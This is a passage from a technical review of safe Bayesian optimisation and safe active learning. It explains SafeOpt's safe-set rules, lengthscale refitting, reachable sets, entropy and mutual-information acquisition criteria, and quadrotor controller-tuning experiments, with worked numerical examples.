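The slope limit is a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that q changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If q(x) is at least lₙ(x), then q at another input x′ is at least lₙ(x) − L d(x, x′), where d is the distance. The new safe set contains every x′ for which this quantity is nonnegative for some x already in the set:

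Sₙ = {x′ in X : lₙ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x in Sₙ₋₁}.

The estimated safe set never shrinks. If the lower bound at x is high enough to classify x′ as safe at one step, it still does so at the next step, because x remains in the set and its lower bound is at least as high.

We apply the rule to the example with L = 1.6, and set β = 1.645 so that the intervals are comparable with the pointwise test. SafeOpt's guarantee requires a β derived from its assumptions, which is usually larger. After the first reading, the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.990 − 1.645 × 0.0995 = 0.826. Dividing by 1.6 gives a safe distance of 0.517, so the set again runs from 0 to 0.5. After a reading of 0.8 at x = 0.5, the lower bound there is 0.642 and the safe distance is 0.401, so the set extends to 0.9. These sets match the pointwise ones only because of the choice of L. With L = 3.2, the first set would end at 0.2.

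After the reading of 0.0, the pointwise rule removes x = 0.5 from the safe set, but SafeOpt keeps it. SafeOpt still uses the earlier lower bound of 0.826 at x = 0, which together with the slope limit implies that q(0.5) is at least 0.026. The GP alone gives x = 0.5 a 35% chance of being unsafe. If the slope limit and the earlier interval are both correct, x = 0.5 is safe and the low reading was partly noise. If either is wrong, SafeOpt may measure again at an input that the latest data suggest could be unsafe.

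A new measurement can produce an interval that conflicts with the old one. For example, a reading of −0.5 at 0.5 would give a new interval from −0.60 to −0.28, while the old one began at 0.09. The intersection would be empty, which means at least one of the intervals was wrong. The formulas assume that this never happens, so a practical program needs a separate instruction to stop or reconsider the model when it does.

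Sui and colleagues also describe a more permissive version, which admits x′ if it is safe by either the slope argument or its own lower bound lₙ(x′). They prove that this version still finds a near-optimal input, but with a worse bound on the number of measurements. It is less sensitive to the choice of L, and they note that L can be set to infinity, so that safety depends on the confidence intervals alone. Even then, the set cannot shrink, because the intervals are still intersected.

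Some later methods derive the slope limit from the kernel. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces L d(x, x′) with a bound based on the RKHS norm, which measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. If the norm of q is at most B, then

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

The square root acts as a distance between the inputs. In the example it is 0.485 for inputs that are 0.5 apart, so B has nearly the same effect as L over short steps. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses the same replacement. The user has to supply B instead of L.

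Another variant keeps the slope limit and drops the GP from the safety test. In LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the noise in each reading must be no larger than a known bound E. A reading z at x then adds every x′ for which

z − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

With L = 1.6 and E = 0.3, the first reading of 1 certifies inputs up to 0.4 as safe, compared with 0.5 under the other rules. The safe set can only grow, and the GP is used only to choose among its members.

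### The rule with lower bounds alone

In practice, L is one more quantity to specify, and a wrong value makes the algorithm either unsafe or needlessly slow. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, therefore modified SafeOpt to use the GP's current lower bounds directly:

Sₙ = {x in X : μₙ(x) − βσₙ(x) ≥ 0}.

In a quadrotor experiment, the algorithm tuned two gains of the position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations with β = 2. The first three flights used nearly identical gains, which established a small safe region around the initial controller. As the region expanded, later flights tested gains that were further apart. None of the 30 evaluations fell below the safety threshold. According to the paper, the threshold cannot equal the initial controller's performance, because the algorithm could not then classify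 any neighbouring controller as safe.

When β is constant, this formula is the pointwise rule with β in place of c. The quadrotor experiments set β to 2 for the whole run, which works more like a tolerance for single queries than like the larger β that SafeOpt's guarantee needs. In the worked example, the first set would end at 0.4 instead of 0.5 if β were 2.

The fuller treatment by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, makes one correction and allows several safety functions qᵢ:

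Sₙ = S₀ ∪ {x in X : μₙ,ᵢ(x) − βσₙ,ᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

The corrected rule always keeps the initial safe set S₀, so the algorithm still has points to measure even if a run of bad readings disqualifies all the others. Under the 2015 formula, the safe set could become empty. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the corrected rule is as safe as the original as long as the confidence intervals hold, but they write that it is difficult to prove that the rule explores everything it could safely reach.

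The table compares the rules in the worked example, with S₀ = {0} and β = 1.645.

| Rule | After z = 0.8 | After z = 0.2 | After z = 0.0 | Can inputs leave the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GP rule | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | Yes, any input |
| Original SafeOpt, L = 1.6 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | No |
| GP lower bounds plus S₀ | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | Yes, except those in S₀ |

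By default, the SafeOpt software library computes the safe set from lower confidence bounds alone, with β = 2 and no Lipschitz constant. The safe set may therefore shrink after a measurement, even in an experiment described as using SafeOpt.

The safe set still usually grows. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), which computes a related kind of set for the states of a controlled process, the set grew by 27.7% over twelve iterations, with slight oscillations. Such temporary losses slow the algorithm somewhat but do no harm, and they allow it to correct an overconfident estimate.

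### What refitting the lengthscale does

The updates described so far assume fixed hyperparameters. When the algorithm refits them, the estimated safe set can change everywhere, even if the system has not changed.

Suppose the true safety function in the example is q(x) = 1 − 0.6x. Of the 21 candidates, those up to x = 1.6 are safe. The readings of 1 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 0.5 are both plausible, since the true values are 1 and 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the safe set that the pointwise rule computes from these two readings with different lengthscales.

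| Lengthscale | Estimated safe set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 0 to 1.8 |

The last row shows the result of refitting the lengthscale. With the prior variance and the noise variance fixed, the marginal likelihood of the two readings is highest at a lengthscale of about 3.5, because two similar readings are most probable under a function that varies slowly. Refitting would double the range of the safe set and admit 1.7 and 1.8, which are unsafe. Under the refitted model, 1.8 has a 95.3% probability of being safe. It is also the most uncertain input in the set, so an algorithm that favours uncertain inputs would measure there next.

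The estimate is also unstable with so little data. If the second reading had been 0.2, the marginal likelihood would have peaked at about 0.53. More measurements make the fit steadier, but *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the marginal likelihood usually has several local peaks, and the optimiser may stop at the wrong one.

Refitting can also shrink the safe set. If later readings reduced the lengthscale from 1 to 0.5, the pointwise rule would remove the inputs 0.8 and 0.9 until there was more evidence for them. SafeOpt's intersection would prevent this correction. A lower bound computed with too long a lengthscale would remain in Cₙ(x) after refitting, so the inputs it had certified would stay in the set permanently. LoSBO avoids this problem because its safe set does not depend on the lengthscale.

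Many users do not refit the hyperparameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues choose them before the experiment and keep them fixed, because estimating them by maximum likelihood while the algorithm selects its own data may produce confidence intervals that miss the true function. They recommend erring towards short lengthscales, which require more measurements but preserve safety. For the quadrotor, they used a lengthscale of 0.05 on a range 0.7 wide. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) also holds the hyperparameters fixed. As a check, the operator can plot the predicted safe set for each parameter and have an expert judge whether it is reasonable.

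Stenger and colleagues list eight safe optimisation studies with fixed hyperparameters, and cite one that reported safety violations because the hyperparameters were misspecified. They acknowledge that it is not always clear how to find suitable values for a truly unknown function. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, varied the fixed lengthscale in simulations of mobile phone antennas. Raising it from 1 to 4 encouraged queries further from the known data, but also widened the estimated safe region, which they warn raises the risk of an unsafe choice.

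The alternative is to refit with restraints, such as the hyperpriors and Schillinger's cap on the lengthscale described earlier. This seems better when the experimenter has only a rough idea of the lengthscale, as long as the first value is deliberately short. The safe set then grows slowly at first, and a lengthscale fitted too long cannot add most of the domain to it after two readings.

### The reachable safe set

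The estimated safe set contains the inputs that the algorithm has certified as safe so far. Sui and colleagues also define a reachable safe set, which describes how far the algorithm could ever expand the estimated set. The reachable set depends on the true function q, the starting inputs and the slope limit.

Suppose the algorithm could measure any input in a set S until it knew q there to within an accuracy ε. It could then certify these inputs:

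R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in X : q(x′) − ε − L d(x′, x) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S}.

Measuring the newly certified inputs may certify others. Applying R_ε repeatedly, starting from S₀, produces a growing sequence of sets. With a finite number of candidates, the sequence eventually stops changing, and its limit is the reachable safe set, R̄_ε(S₀).

For q(x) = 1 − 0.6x, L = 1.6 and ε = 0.1, the calculation starts at x = 0, where the value is 1. The safe distance is (1 − 0.1)/1.6 = 0.56, so the set extends to 0.5. At 0.5 the value is 0.7 and the safe distance is 0.375, so the set extends to 0.8. Further rounds extend it to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. At 1.3 the value is 0.22, and the safe distance of 0.075 is shorter than the 0.1 gap to the next candidate. The reachable safe set therefore ends at 1.3, although 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 are also safe.

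The reachable set grows as q is known more accurately. It ends at 1.0 with ε = 0.3 and at 1.5 with perfect knowledge of q. It still falls short of 1.6 because of the spacing of the candidates and because the slope limit is much steeper than the actual slope of 0.6. The method also cannot reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap, however good the values of f are there.

As long as the confidence intervals hold, the set certified by the original SafeOpt rule stays within R̄₀(S₀), the largest set the rule could certify if the function were known exactly. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified set eventually covers R̄_ε(S₀). They therefore judge the algorithm against the best input in R̄_ε(S₀), because no method that relies on the same slope limit and accuracy could be sure of finding a better input safely.

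This limit does not apply to the rules that use GP lower bounds directly. A Gaussian kernel assumes that q is very smooth, which is a much stronger assumption than a maximum slope, so precise measurements up to 1.3 also greatly reduce the uncertainty at 1.4. With enough repeated measurements, the pointwise rule would certify 1.4 in this example, while the slope argument with ε = 0.1 never would. That certification depends on the kernel correctly describing the shape of q beyond the data.

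## Which safe measurement teaches the most

In safe active learning, the acquisition function should be highest where a measurement would most improve the model of f. The usual acquisition functions come from information theory and use entropy to measure uncertainty.

### Entropy and the edge of the domain

The entropy of a random quantity y with density p is the expected value of −log p(y), and it is larger when the distribution is more spread out. A GP model of f predicts that a reading at x will be Gaussian, with some mean m and variance s² = σ²(x) + τ². For this density,

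−log p(y) = ½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)² / (2s²).

The expected value of (y − m)² is s², so the last term averages ½, and the entropy is

H = ½ log(2πs²) + ½ = ½ log(2πe s²).

H does not depend on the mean, and it increases with s². So if the noise is the same everywhere, the input with the highest entropy is the one with the largest posterior variance. Schreiter and colleagues chose their queries this way.

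With a fixed kernel, the variance does not depend on the readings, so an experimenter could plan every measurement in advance, as Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) point out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*. With a safety constraint, the experimenter cannot do this, because the estimated safe set changes with the readings.

Krause and colleagues found that choosing sensor positions by entropy, for example for thermometers in a laboratory, tends to put the sensors along the walls. This happens because the positions that are most uncertain given one another are as far apart as possible. But a sensor on the boundary wastes information, because part of the region it could describe lies outside the area of interest. With a Gaussian kernel, every position for a first reading has the same entropy, yet a reading at the end of a long interval removes only half as much total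 variance as one in the middle. A reading in the corner of a large rectangle removes a quarter as much as one at the center.

Their remedy is a criterion that Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984. It selects the set of inputs A with the highest mutual information with the remaining inputs, meaning that readings at A reduce the entropy of the rest the most:

I(A; rest) = H(rest) − H(rest | A).

When inputs join A one at a time, the gain from adding x is

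½ log [ s²(x | A) / s²(x | other unmeasured inputs) ].

The numerator is the variance that the entropy criterion uses. The denominator is small when the other unmeasured inputs would predict x well, so the ratio favours central positions. In one example, the inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the lengthscale and prior variance are both 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only reading is at 0.

| Input | Variance given the reading at 0 | Variance given the other unmeasured inputs | Gain in mutual information |
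|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Entropy selects 3, at the edge, by a tiny margin. Mutual information selects 2, which says more about its neighbours.

Finding the best set of inputs of a given size is NP-complete. Krause and colleagues prove that greedily adding one input at a time still gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible mutual information, apart from a small discretisation error. In a test that placed up to five sensors among 16 positions, the greedy method came within 5% of the optimum.

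"Mutual information" can also mean what a reading reveals about the whole function f, including its value at x. That quantity is ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/τ²), which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does when the noise is constant. The correction for edges comes from leaving out what the reading reveals about f(x).

Another way to avoid the edges is to choose the measurement that leaves the lowest average variance. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) contrasts this rule, named after Cohn, with MacKay's rule of measuring where the variance is largest.

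### When the edge is unsafe

A safety constraint often rules out the border of the domain. The most uncertain permitted input then tends to lie on the edge of the estimated safe set. A measurement there is useful because it also gives the model information about inputs just outside the set, some of which may be safe. In the earlier worked example, a measurement at the edge extended the set from 0.5 to 0.9.

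A safety constraint makes mutual information a less attractive criterion. If the algorithm computes it over only the current safe set, it doesn't count information about inputs outside that set, so queries move towards the interior and the set expands more slowly. Computing it over the whole domain instead counts information about f at unsafe inputs that nobody will ever use.

In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Decision-Making*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to choose queries. For unconstrained problems, they correct the entropy with a mutual-information term so that queries do not cluster near the border. For safe learning, they instead use plain entropy plus a penalty for queries that are likely to be unsafe, and they simulate problems in which the centre of the domain is safe.

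Once the safe set stops growing, its edge becomes a fixed boundary, and selecting measurements by entropy again wastes some of them on unneeded information. Minimizing the average variance over the safe set would then be a better criterion, but the algorithm cannot be sure that growth has ended.

### Several correlated outputs

An engine test may have to model several quantities, some of which are more expensive to measure than others. Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer (2022), in *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, choose both the input x and the output p to measure there. Their model writes each output as a weighted sum of shared latent functions, each with its own GP:

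fₚ(x) = Σₗ Wₚₗ gₗ(x).

Two outputs that depend on the same latent function are correlated, so measuring one reduces uncertainty about the other. The algorithm selects the permitted pair (x, p) with the highest entropy. If every query measures all the outputs, the determinant of their covariance matrix replaces the variance in the entropy formula. A separate GP models the safety function.

The experiments compared this method with active selection using an independent GP for each output, and with random safe selection using the correlated model. The first simulation had one input and two outputs, and the second had two inputs and four outputs. The engine task was to model hydrocarbons and oxygen in the exhaust while keeping a temperature below a limit. The table gives the number of queries each method needed, after the initial data, to reach a given root mean squared error.

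| Task (target error) | Active, correlated | Active, independent | Random, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation (0.4) | 13 | 27 | 31 |
| Second simulation (0.6) | 44 | 76 | 62 |
| Engine emissions (1.0) | 7 | 16 | Several hundred |

In the second simulation, random queries with the correlated model did better than active queries with independent models, so modeling the correlations mattered more there than choosing the inputs actively. On the engine data, active selection mattered much more. The correlated active method made 96% to 99% of its queries at safe inputs. Without the safety constraint, that share fell to 27% in the first simulation, 78% in the second and 86% on the engine.

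Li and colleagues also prove that, for fixed hyperparameters and common kernels, the average predictive variance over inputs from the successive safe sets falls to zero. The result does not establish how large those sets become.

### Systems that change over time

If a sensor drifts or a process varies with the seasons, a reading becomes less informative as time passes. The GP then needs time as an additional input, which the experimenter cannot choose. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, argue that entropy is a poor criterion for choosing measurements in this setting, because a reading at the boundary barely reduces uncertainty at later times.

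They start from the average-variance rule, which they call IMSPE, for integrated mean squared prediction error. It selects the input x\* that minimises

∫ σ²(x | data, x\*) dμ(x),

where the measure μ sets how much each input counts. In their one-dimensional example, the lengthscale is 1, the only reading is at x = 1, and μ is a standard Gaussian centred on zero. The best next input is about −0.55, on the other side of the centre. Entropy would instead go as far from the reading as the domain allows.

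The time-aware version, T-IMSPE, also averages over time, from the moment of measurement to a chosen horizon. The integral has a closed form for a Gaussian kernel and a uniform or Gaussian μ. After a matrix factorisation that GP training already requires, scoring a candidate takes about as much computation as finding its entropy.

Three experiments compared the criteria at a required safety probability of 97.7%. In the seasonal experiment, a two-dimensional function rotated with a period of about 12.6 time steps, and the algorithm made 100 queries after eight initial readings. T-IMSPE needed 40% fewer queries than entropy to reach the same median error, getting there after 30% of the run instead of 50%. More than 99.5% of the queries were safe under every criterion. Plain IMSPE did slightly worse than T-IMSPE on average but did better between 40% and 90% of the run, so much of the gain over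 entropy probably came from averaging the variance rather than from looking ahead.

In the drift experiment, the safe area shrank by about half while the range of the function grew more than 150-fold. T-IMSPE had lower errors than entropy in all 11 comparisons and lower errors than IMSPE in ten. About 96% of the queries were safe under each criterion, slightly below the required probability.

T-IMSPE's largest saving over entropy came on a simulated version of the fuel injection system, where the algorithm chose one step at a time instead of a whole ramp. Because the system's current output depends on earlier inputs, T-IMSPE averaged over possible input histories instead of future times. It needed 250 steps to reach the mean error that entropy reached after 1,000, and 99.2% of its queries were at safe inputs, compared with 97.5% for entropy.

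Average variance (IMSPE) is not the better choice for every system. When Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer removed the seasonal change from their first experiment, entropy performed better. They report that statisticians, who tend to keep hyperparameters fixed, prefer average variance, while machine learning researchers, who refit them, prefer entropy. In preliminary tests on static systems, they found support for both preferences.

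### Differential equations

Glass and colleagues model systems with differential equations and use a GP to describe the right-hand side g. An experimenter cannot measure g directly or steer the system precisely to the state where g is most uncertain. A query sets only the initial state, and the system then produces a series of readings y.

Glass and colleagues score an initial state by the mutual information between that series and g:

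I(y; g) = H(y) − H(y | g).

If g were known, only measurement noise would remain, so H(y | g) is the same for every initial state and the algorithm just maximises H(y). The Gaussian formula does not apply here, so the algorithm samples K trajectories x¹, …, xᴷ, as it does for the safety check, and adds noise to get simulated series y¹, …, yᴷ. The estimate is

H(y) ≈ −(1/K) Σₘ log [ (1/K) Σₗ N(yᵐ | xˡ, noise) ],

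where N is the Gaussian density of the readings around a trajectory. If the trajectories nearly coincide, each simulated series is probable under all of them and the entropy is low. If they spread out, each series fits only its own trajectory and the entropy is high. However, the estimate can exceed the entropy of the noise by at most log K on average, so with few samples, very uncertain initial states receive almost the same score. Glass and colleagues also propose scoring the empirical covariance of the trajectories, which has no such ceiling.

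The method was also tested on a model of predator and prey populations. As with the oscillator described earlier, the prediction error fell faster than with randomly chosen initial states. In both tests, the method also learned sooner which initial states were safe. However, random selection is a weak baseline, and neither test used a physical system.

### Informative about f or informative about q

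All the criteria so far measure what a query reveals about the function to be learned, but a different query may be more useful for widening the safe set. Suppose the candidates are spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 6, and the initial readings are at 0 and 3, with z = 1 at both. The prior variances are 1, the noise variances are 0.01, and the tolerance is 0.05. The lengthscale is 1 for f and 2 for q. The estimated safe set then runs from 0 to 4. The table compares a query in the gap between the readings with one at the edge of the safe set, assuming that the new safety reading equals its predicted mean.

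| Query | Standard deviation of f | Standard deviation of q | New end of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 4.2 |
| 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 4.9 |

The entropy criterion selects 1.5, because f is most uncertain in the gap. The query at 4.0 is slightly less informative about f but extends the safe set more than four times as far. The conflict matters little here, since the next query for f would be at the new edge, 4.2. With many inputs and an f that varies much faster than q, the algorithm could fill a long series of gaps before it expanded the safe set.

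The conflict largely disappears when f and q depend on the same measured quantity, as they do in the injection system. It is also mild when q is easy to learn. In the engine data that Li, Rakitsch and Zimmer used, temperature was easier to model than emissions, which may be why queries chosen to learn about emissions were rarely unsafe.

### Scoring a query by the safety of other inputs

A simple way to favour expansion is to measure where q is most uncertain. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, object that uncertainty about q is only a proxy for uncertainty about safety. If q is predicted to be 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its value is quite uncertain, but the input is almost certainly safe. Their criterion, ISE, quantifies how much information a measurement at a safe input x would give about whether another input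 x′ is safe. It does not use f, but a later extension combines it with optimisation.

The calculation starts with a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 if q(x′) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. If the model gives x′ a probability p of being unsafe, the entropy of this variable is

H(x′) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is highest, at ln 2 = 0.69, when the odds are even, and close to zero when the model is confident either way. The information gained from a reading at x is the current entropy at x′ minus its expected value after the reading. That expectation has no closed form, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation,

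H(x′) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁R²), with R = μ(x′)/σ(x′) and c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

Averaging over the possible readings is then a Gaussian integral. Let ρ be the posterior correlation between q(x) and q(x′), and let

r = ρ² σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + τ²).

This is the fraction of the variance at x′ that the reading would remove. With c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.082, the information gain is

I(x, x′) = ln 2 · [exp(−c₁R²) − √((1 − r)/(1 + c₂r)) · exp(−c₁R²/(1 + c₂r))].

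The algorithm then finds the pair (x, x′) with the highest gain and measures at x. The query x has to be in the estimated safe set, but x′ can be anywhere.

In the earlier worked example, a single reading of 1 at x = 0 permitted queries up to x = 0.5. The table shows what a query at 0.5 would reveal about several other inputs.

| Other input x′ | Probability of being unsafe | Variance removed | Information gain |
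|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the query itself) | 0.03 | 96% | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 87% | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 49% | 0.18 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 18% | 0.06 |

The gain is highest at 0.9, where safety is uncertain and the query is close enough to reduce that uncertainty. A query at 0.3 would gain at most 0.22, so the algorithm measures at 0.5. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant to identify inputs near the boundary, or a grid of candidates, but it has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem with twice as many dimensions as the input.

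The convergence theorem assumes that q has a bounded RKHS norm under the chosen kernel, that the safe set stops expanding after some step, and that the absolute value of the posterior mean on that set stays below a bound M. The maximum information that N readings can provide must also grow more slowly than N, as it does for common kernels. Under these conditions, the posterior variance eventually falls below any chosen ε throughout the safe set, so the algorithm cannot leave a region uncertain forever if the set might have grown from it. This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's, which identifies a reachable set that the algorithm must cover.

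The theorem also gives a sufficient number of measurements, but this number is far too large to be a practical guide. It depends on a factor exp(−c₁M²/ε), and the number exceeds 10²² when M = 1 and both ε and the noise variance are 0.01.

In practice ISE explores much faster than this. Bottero and colleagues compared it with the exploration phase of StageOpt, a SafeOpt variant that expands the safe set first and optimises afterwards. All methods used confidence bounds with β = 2. On 100 two-dimensional functions drawn from a GP, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with the best Lipschitz constant tested. ISE did about as well as a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant.

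In a one-dimensional test with q(x) = e⁻ˣ + 0.05, a wrong constant slowed StageOpt. If the constant was too low, the algorithm measured far inside the safe region, where readings were unlikely to expand it. If the constant was too high, the algorithm could run out of inputs that seemed able to expand the region.

ISE also explored the gains of two simulated controllers. For an inverted pendulum with a limit on angular velocity, it eventually classified the whole true safe set as safe. For a pole balanced on a cart, with three gains and a limit on the pole's angle, ISE and StageOpt expanded the set at similar rates. However, 5.5% of ISE's evaluations and 5.0% of StageOpt's were unsafe, above the 2.3% tolerance that corresponds to β = 2. On the functions drawn from a GP, where the model was correct by construction, at most 0.05% of evaluations were unsafe. The higher rates on the cart therefore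 suggest that the GP did not match the real constraint, which a better acquisition function cannot fix.

ISE had its clearest advantage over variance-based exploration when the noise differed between regions. If the posterior variance is 0.2, a reading with noise variance 0.05 reduces the variance at its own input by 80%, while one with noise variance 0.5 reduces it by only 29%. A rule based on posterior variance scores both readings equally, but ISE includes the noise in r. Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions, with the two noise levels in opposite halves of the domain, and searched along random lines to keep the optimisation manageable. ISE certified inputs further from the start as safe and found better safe values than the variance-based methods, which stayed close to the start.

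## SafeOpt and its successors: searching for the best safe input

In safe Bayesian optimisation, the best input may lie outside the estimated safe set, so the algorithm must use some of its queries to widen the set, sometimes at inputs where f is low. SafeOpt and its successors differ mainly in how they divide their queries between widening the safe set and finding the maximum inside it.

### Expanders and maximisers

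SafeOpt sorts the inputs in its safe set S by what a measurement there could achieve. Let l_f(x) and u_f(x) be the lower and upper confidence bounds on f at x, and let l_q(x) and u_q(x) be those on q. A maximiser is a safe input that could still have the highest f:

M = {x in S : u_f(x) ≥ l_f(x′) for every x′ in S}.

An input fails this test when the top of its interval lies below the bottom of some other input's interval. An expander is a safe input whose measurement could bring new inputs into the set:

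G = {x in S : u_q(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ outside S}.

This is the slope test used to update the safe set, but with the upper bound instead of the lower one. An input passes if the highest plausible value of q there would be enough to certify at least one more input as safe.

SafeOpt then measures the most uncertain input in the union of the two sets:

xₙ₊₁ = argmax w(x) over all x in G ∪ M,

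where w(x) is the width of the confidence interval at x. In the original paper, one function determines both performance and safety, so each input has one width. With separate functions, w(x) is the larger of the two widths.

In the example from the section on safe sets, the safety readings were 1 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 0.5. With β = 1.645 and L = 1.6, the safe set ran from 0 to 0.9. Suppose f has the same kernel and noise as q, and its readings at the same two inputs were 1.5 and 0.8. Then the highest lower bound on f is 1.31, at x = 0.

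| Input x | Upper bound on q | Upper bound on f | Width | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 0.32 | Maximiser |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 0.28 | Maximiser |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 0.28 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.29 | Expander |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 | Expander |

The maximisers are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the expanders run from 0.4 to 0.9. SafeOpt measures at 0.9, where the interval is widest. That input cannot be the best, since its upper bound on f is only 0.71, so the query serves just to extend the safe set.

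If the run stopped here, SafeOpt would recommend x = 0, the input with the highest lower bound on f. Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when the widest interval in G ∪ M is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

The version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant needs a different test for expanders. To test an input x, Berkenkamp and colleagues add an imaginary, noise-free reading at x to the GP, set it equal to the upper bound there, and count how many new inputs would then qualify as safe. In the example, this test removes 0.4 from the expanders and keeps 0.5 to 0.9.

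### The first tests

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler rules. GP-UCB, a standard method for unconstrained problems, measures at the input with the highest upper bound μ_f(x) + βσ_f(x) in the whole domain. Safe-UCB does the same but considers only inputs certified as safe, and it has no separate step for widening the safe set.

SafeOpt came closer on average than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value in tests on 100 random functions of two inputs, with 100 safe starting points per function and 100 queries per run. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because the inputs that would have expanded the safe set had low values, just above the safety threshold. GP-UCB found higher values than either but made a number of unsafe queries.

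The other tests replayed existing data. One used public ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above that average. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below it.

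The medical test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations, to find the configuration that produced the most muscle activity. In both replays, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored much of the reachable set with very few unsafe choices, and their average results were close. SafeOpt's extra sampling at the edge of the safe set therefore made a clear difference only on the random functions.

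### Several constraints on a flying robot

A single function often doesn't suit both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a robot whose shortest path may pass close to an obstacle, while safety requires the robot to keep its distance. Their extension of SafeOpt, SafeOpt-MC, allows several safety functions. It counts an input as an expander if an optimistic value of at least one safety function at that input would let some input outside the safe set pass the slope test.

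The algorithm compares the widths of all the functions and measures at the input with the largest width. This comparison is misleading when the functions have different units or ranges, because a width of 0.1 may be large for one function and negligible for another. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or dividing each width by a measure of that function's prior spread.

They tested the method on a small commercial quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In the 30-flight experiment described earlier, the drone had to move one metre sideways in each five-second flight. The two gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, and both started at −0.4, which gave a stable but poor controller. Any controller that performed much worse than this one counted as unsafe. The final controller responded quickly and smoothly. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with both gains at 0.1, where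 the model was most uncertain, and made the drone unstable.

A second experiment tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller, a time constant and a damping ratio. Performance was the tracking error during the same manoeuvre. When the only safety limit was on this error, the algorithm moved towards short time constants, which make the drone react aggressively. These settings also amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed. Earlier error measurements had not indicated the failure, because the error changed abruptly when the controller failed, and a GP with this kind of kernel cannot predict such a jump.

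Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity, which rises when the drone begins to oscillate. This time the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous settings and improved performance by raising the damping ratio. The crash happened because the original safety function did not measure the danger, so a better rule for choosing queries would not have prevented it.

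In a third task, the drone flew a circle of one-metre radius at one metre per second, with limits of 0.2 metres on the tracking error and 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity. The experimenters then included the speed in the GP as a context, an input that affects the result but that the optimiser does not choose. This let the optimiser use data from slow flights to identify parameters that were safe at slightly higher speeds. The drone gradually reached 1.8 metres per second, with safe parameters throughout, and the best time constant became longer as the speed increased.

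### A long boundary around a known optimum

SafeOpt's rule wastes measurements when the safe set has a long boundary that is irrelevant to the optimum. Suppose there are two inputs and the safe region is a square, 30 lengthscales on each side. The model already shows that f is low near the edge and everywhere beyond it. Near the middle, f has two peaks, far apart, with true heights of 1.0 and 0.9, and the only thing left to learn is which is higher.

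To keep the arithmetic simple, we represent the edge by 40 inputs spaced three lengthscales apart, so a reading at one gives almost no information about the next. A real edge would have more candidates. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2, the confidence interval at any of these 42 inputs is about 0.4/√n wide after n readings there.

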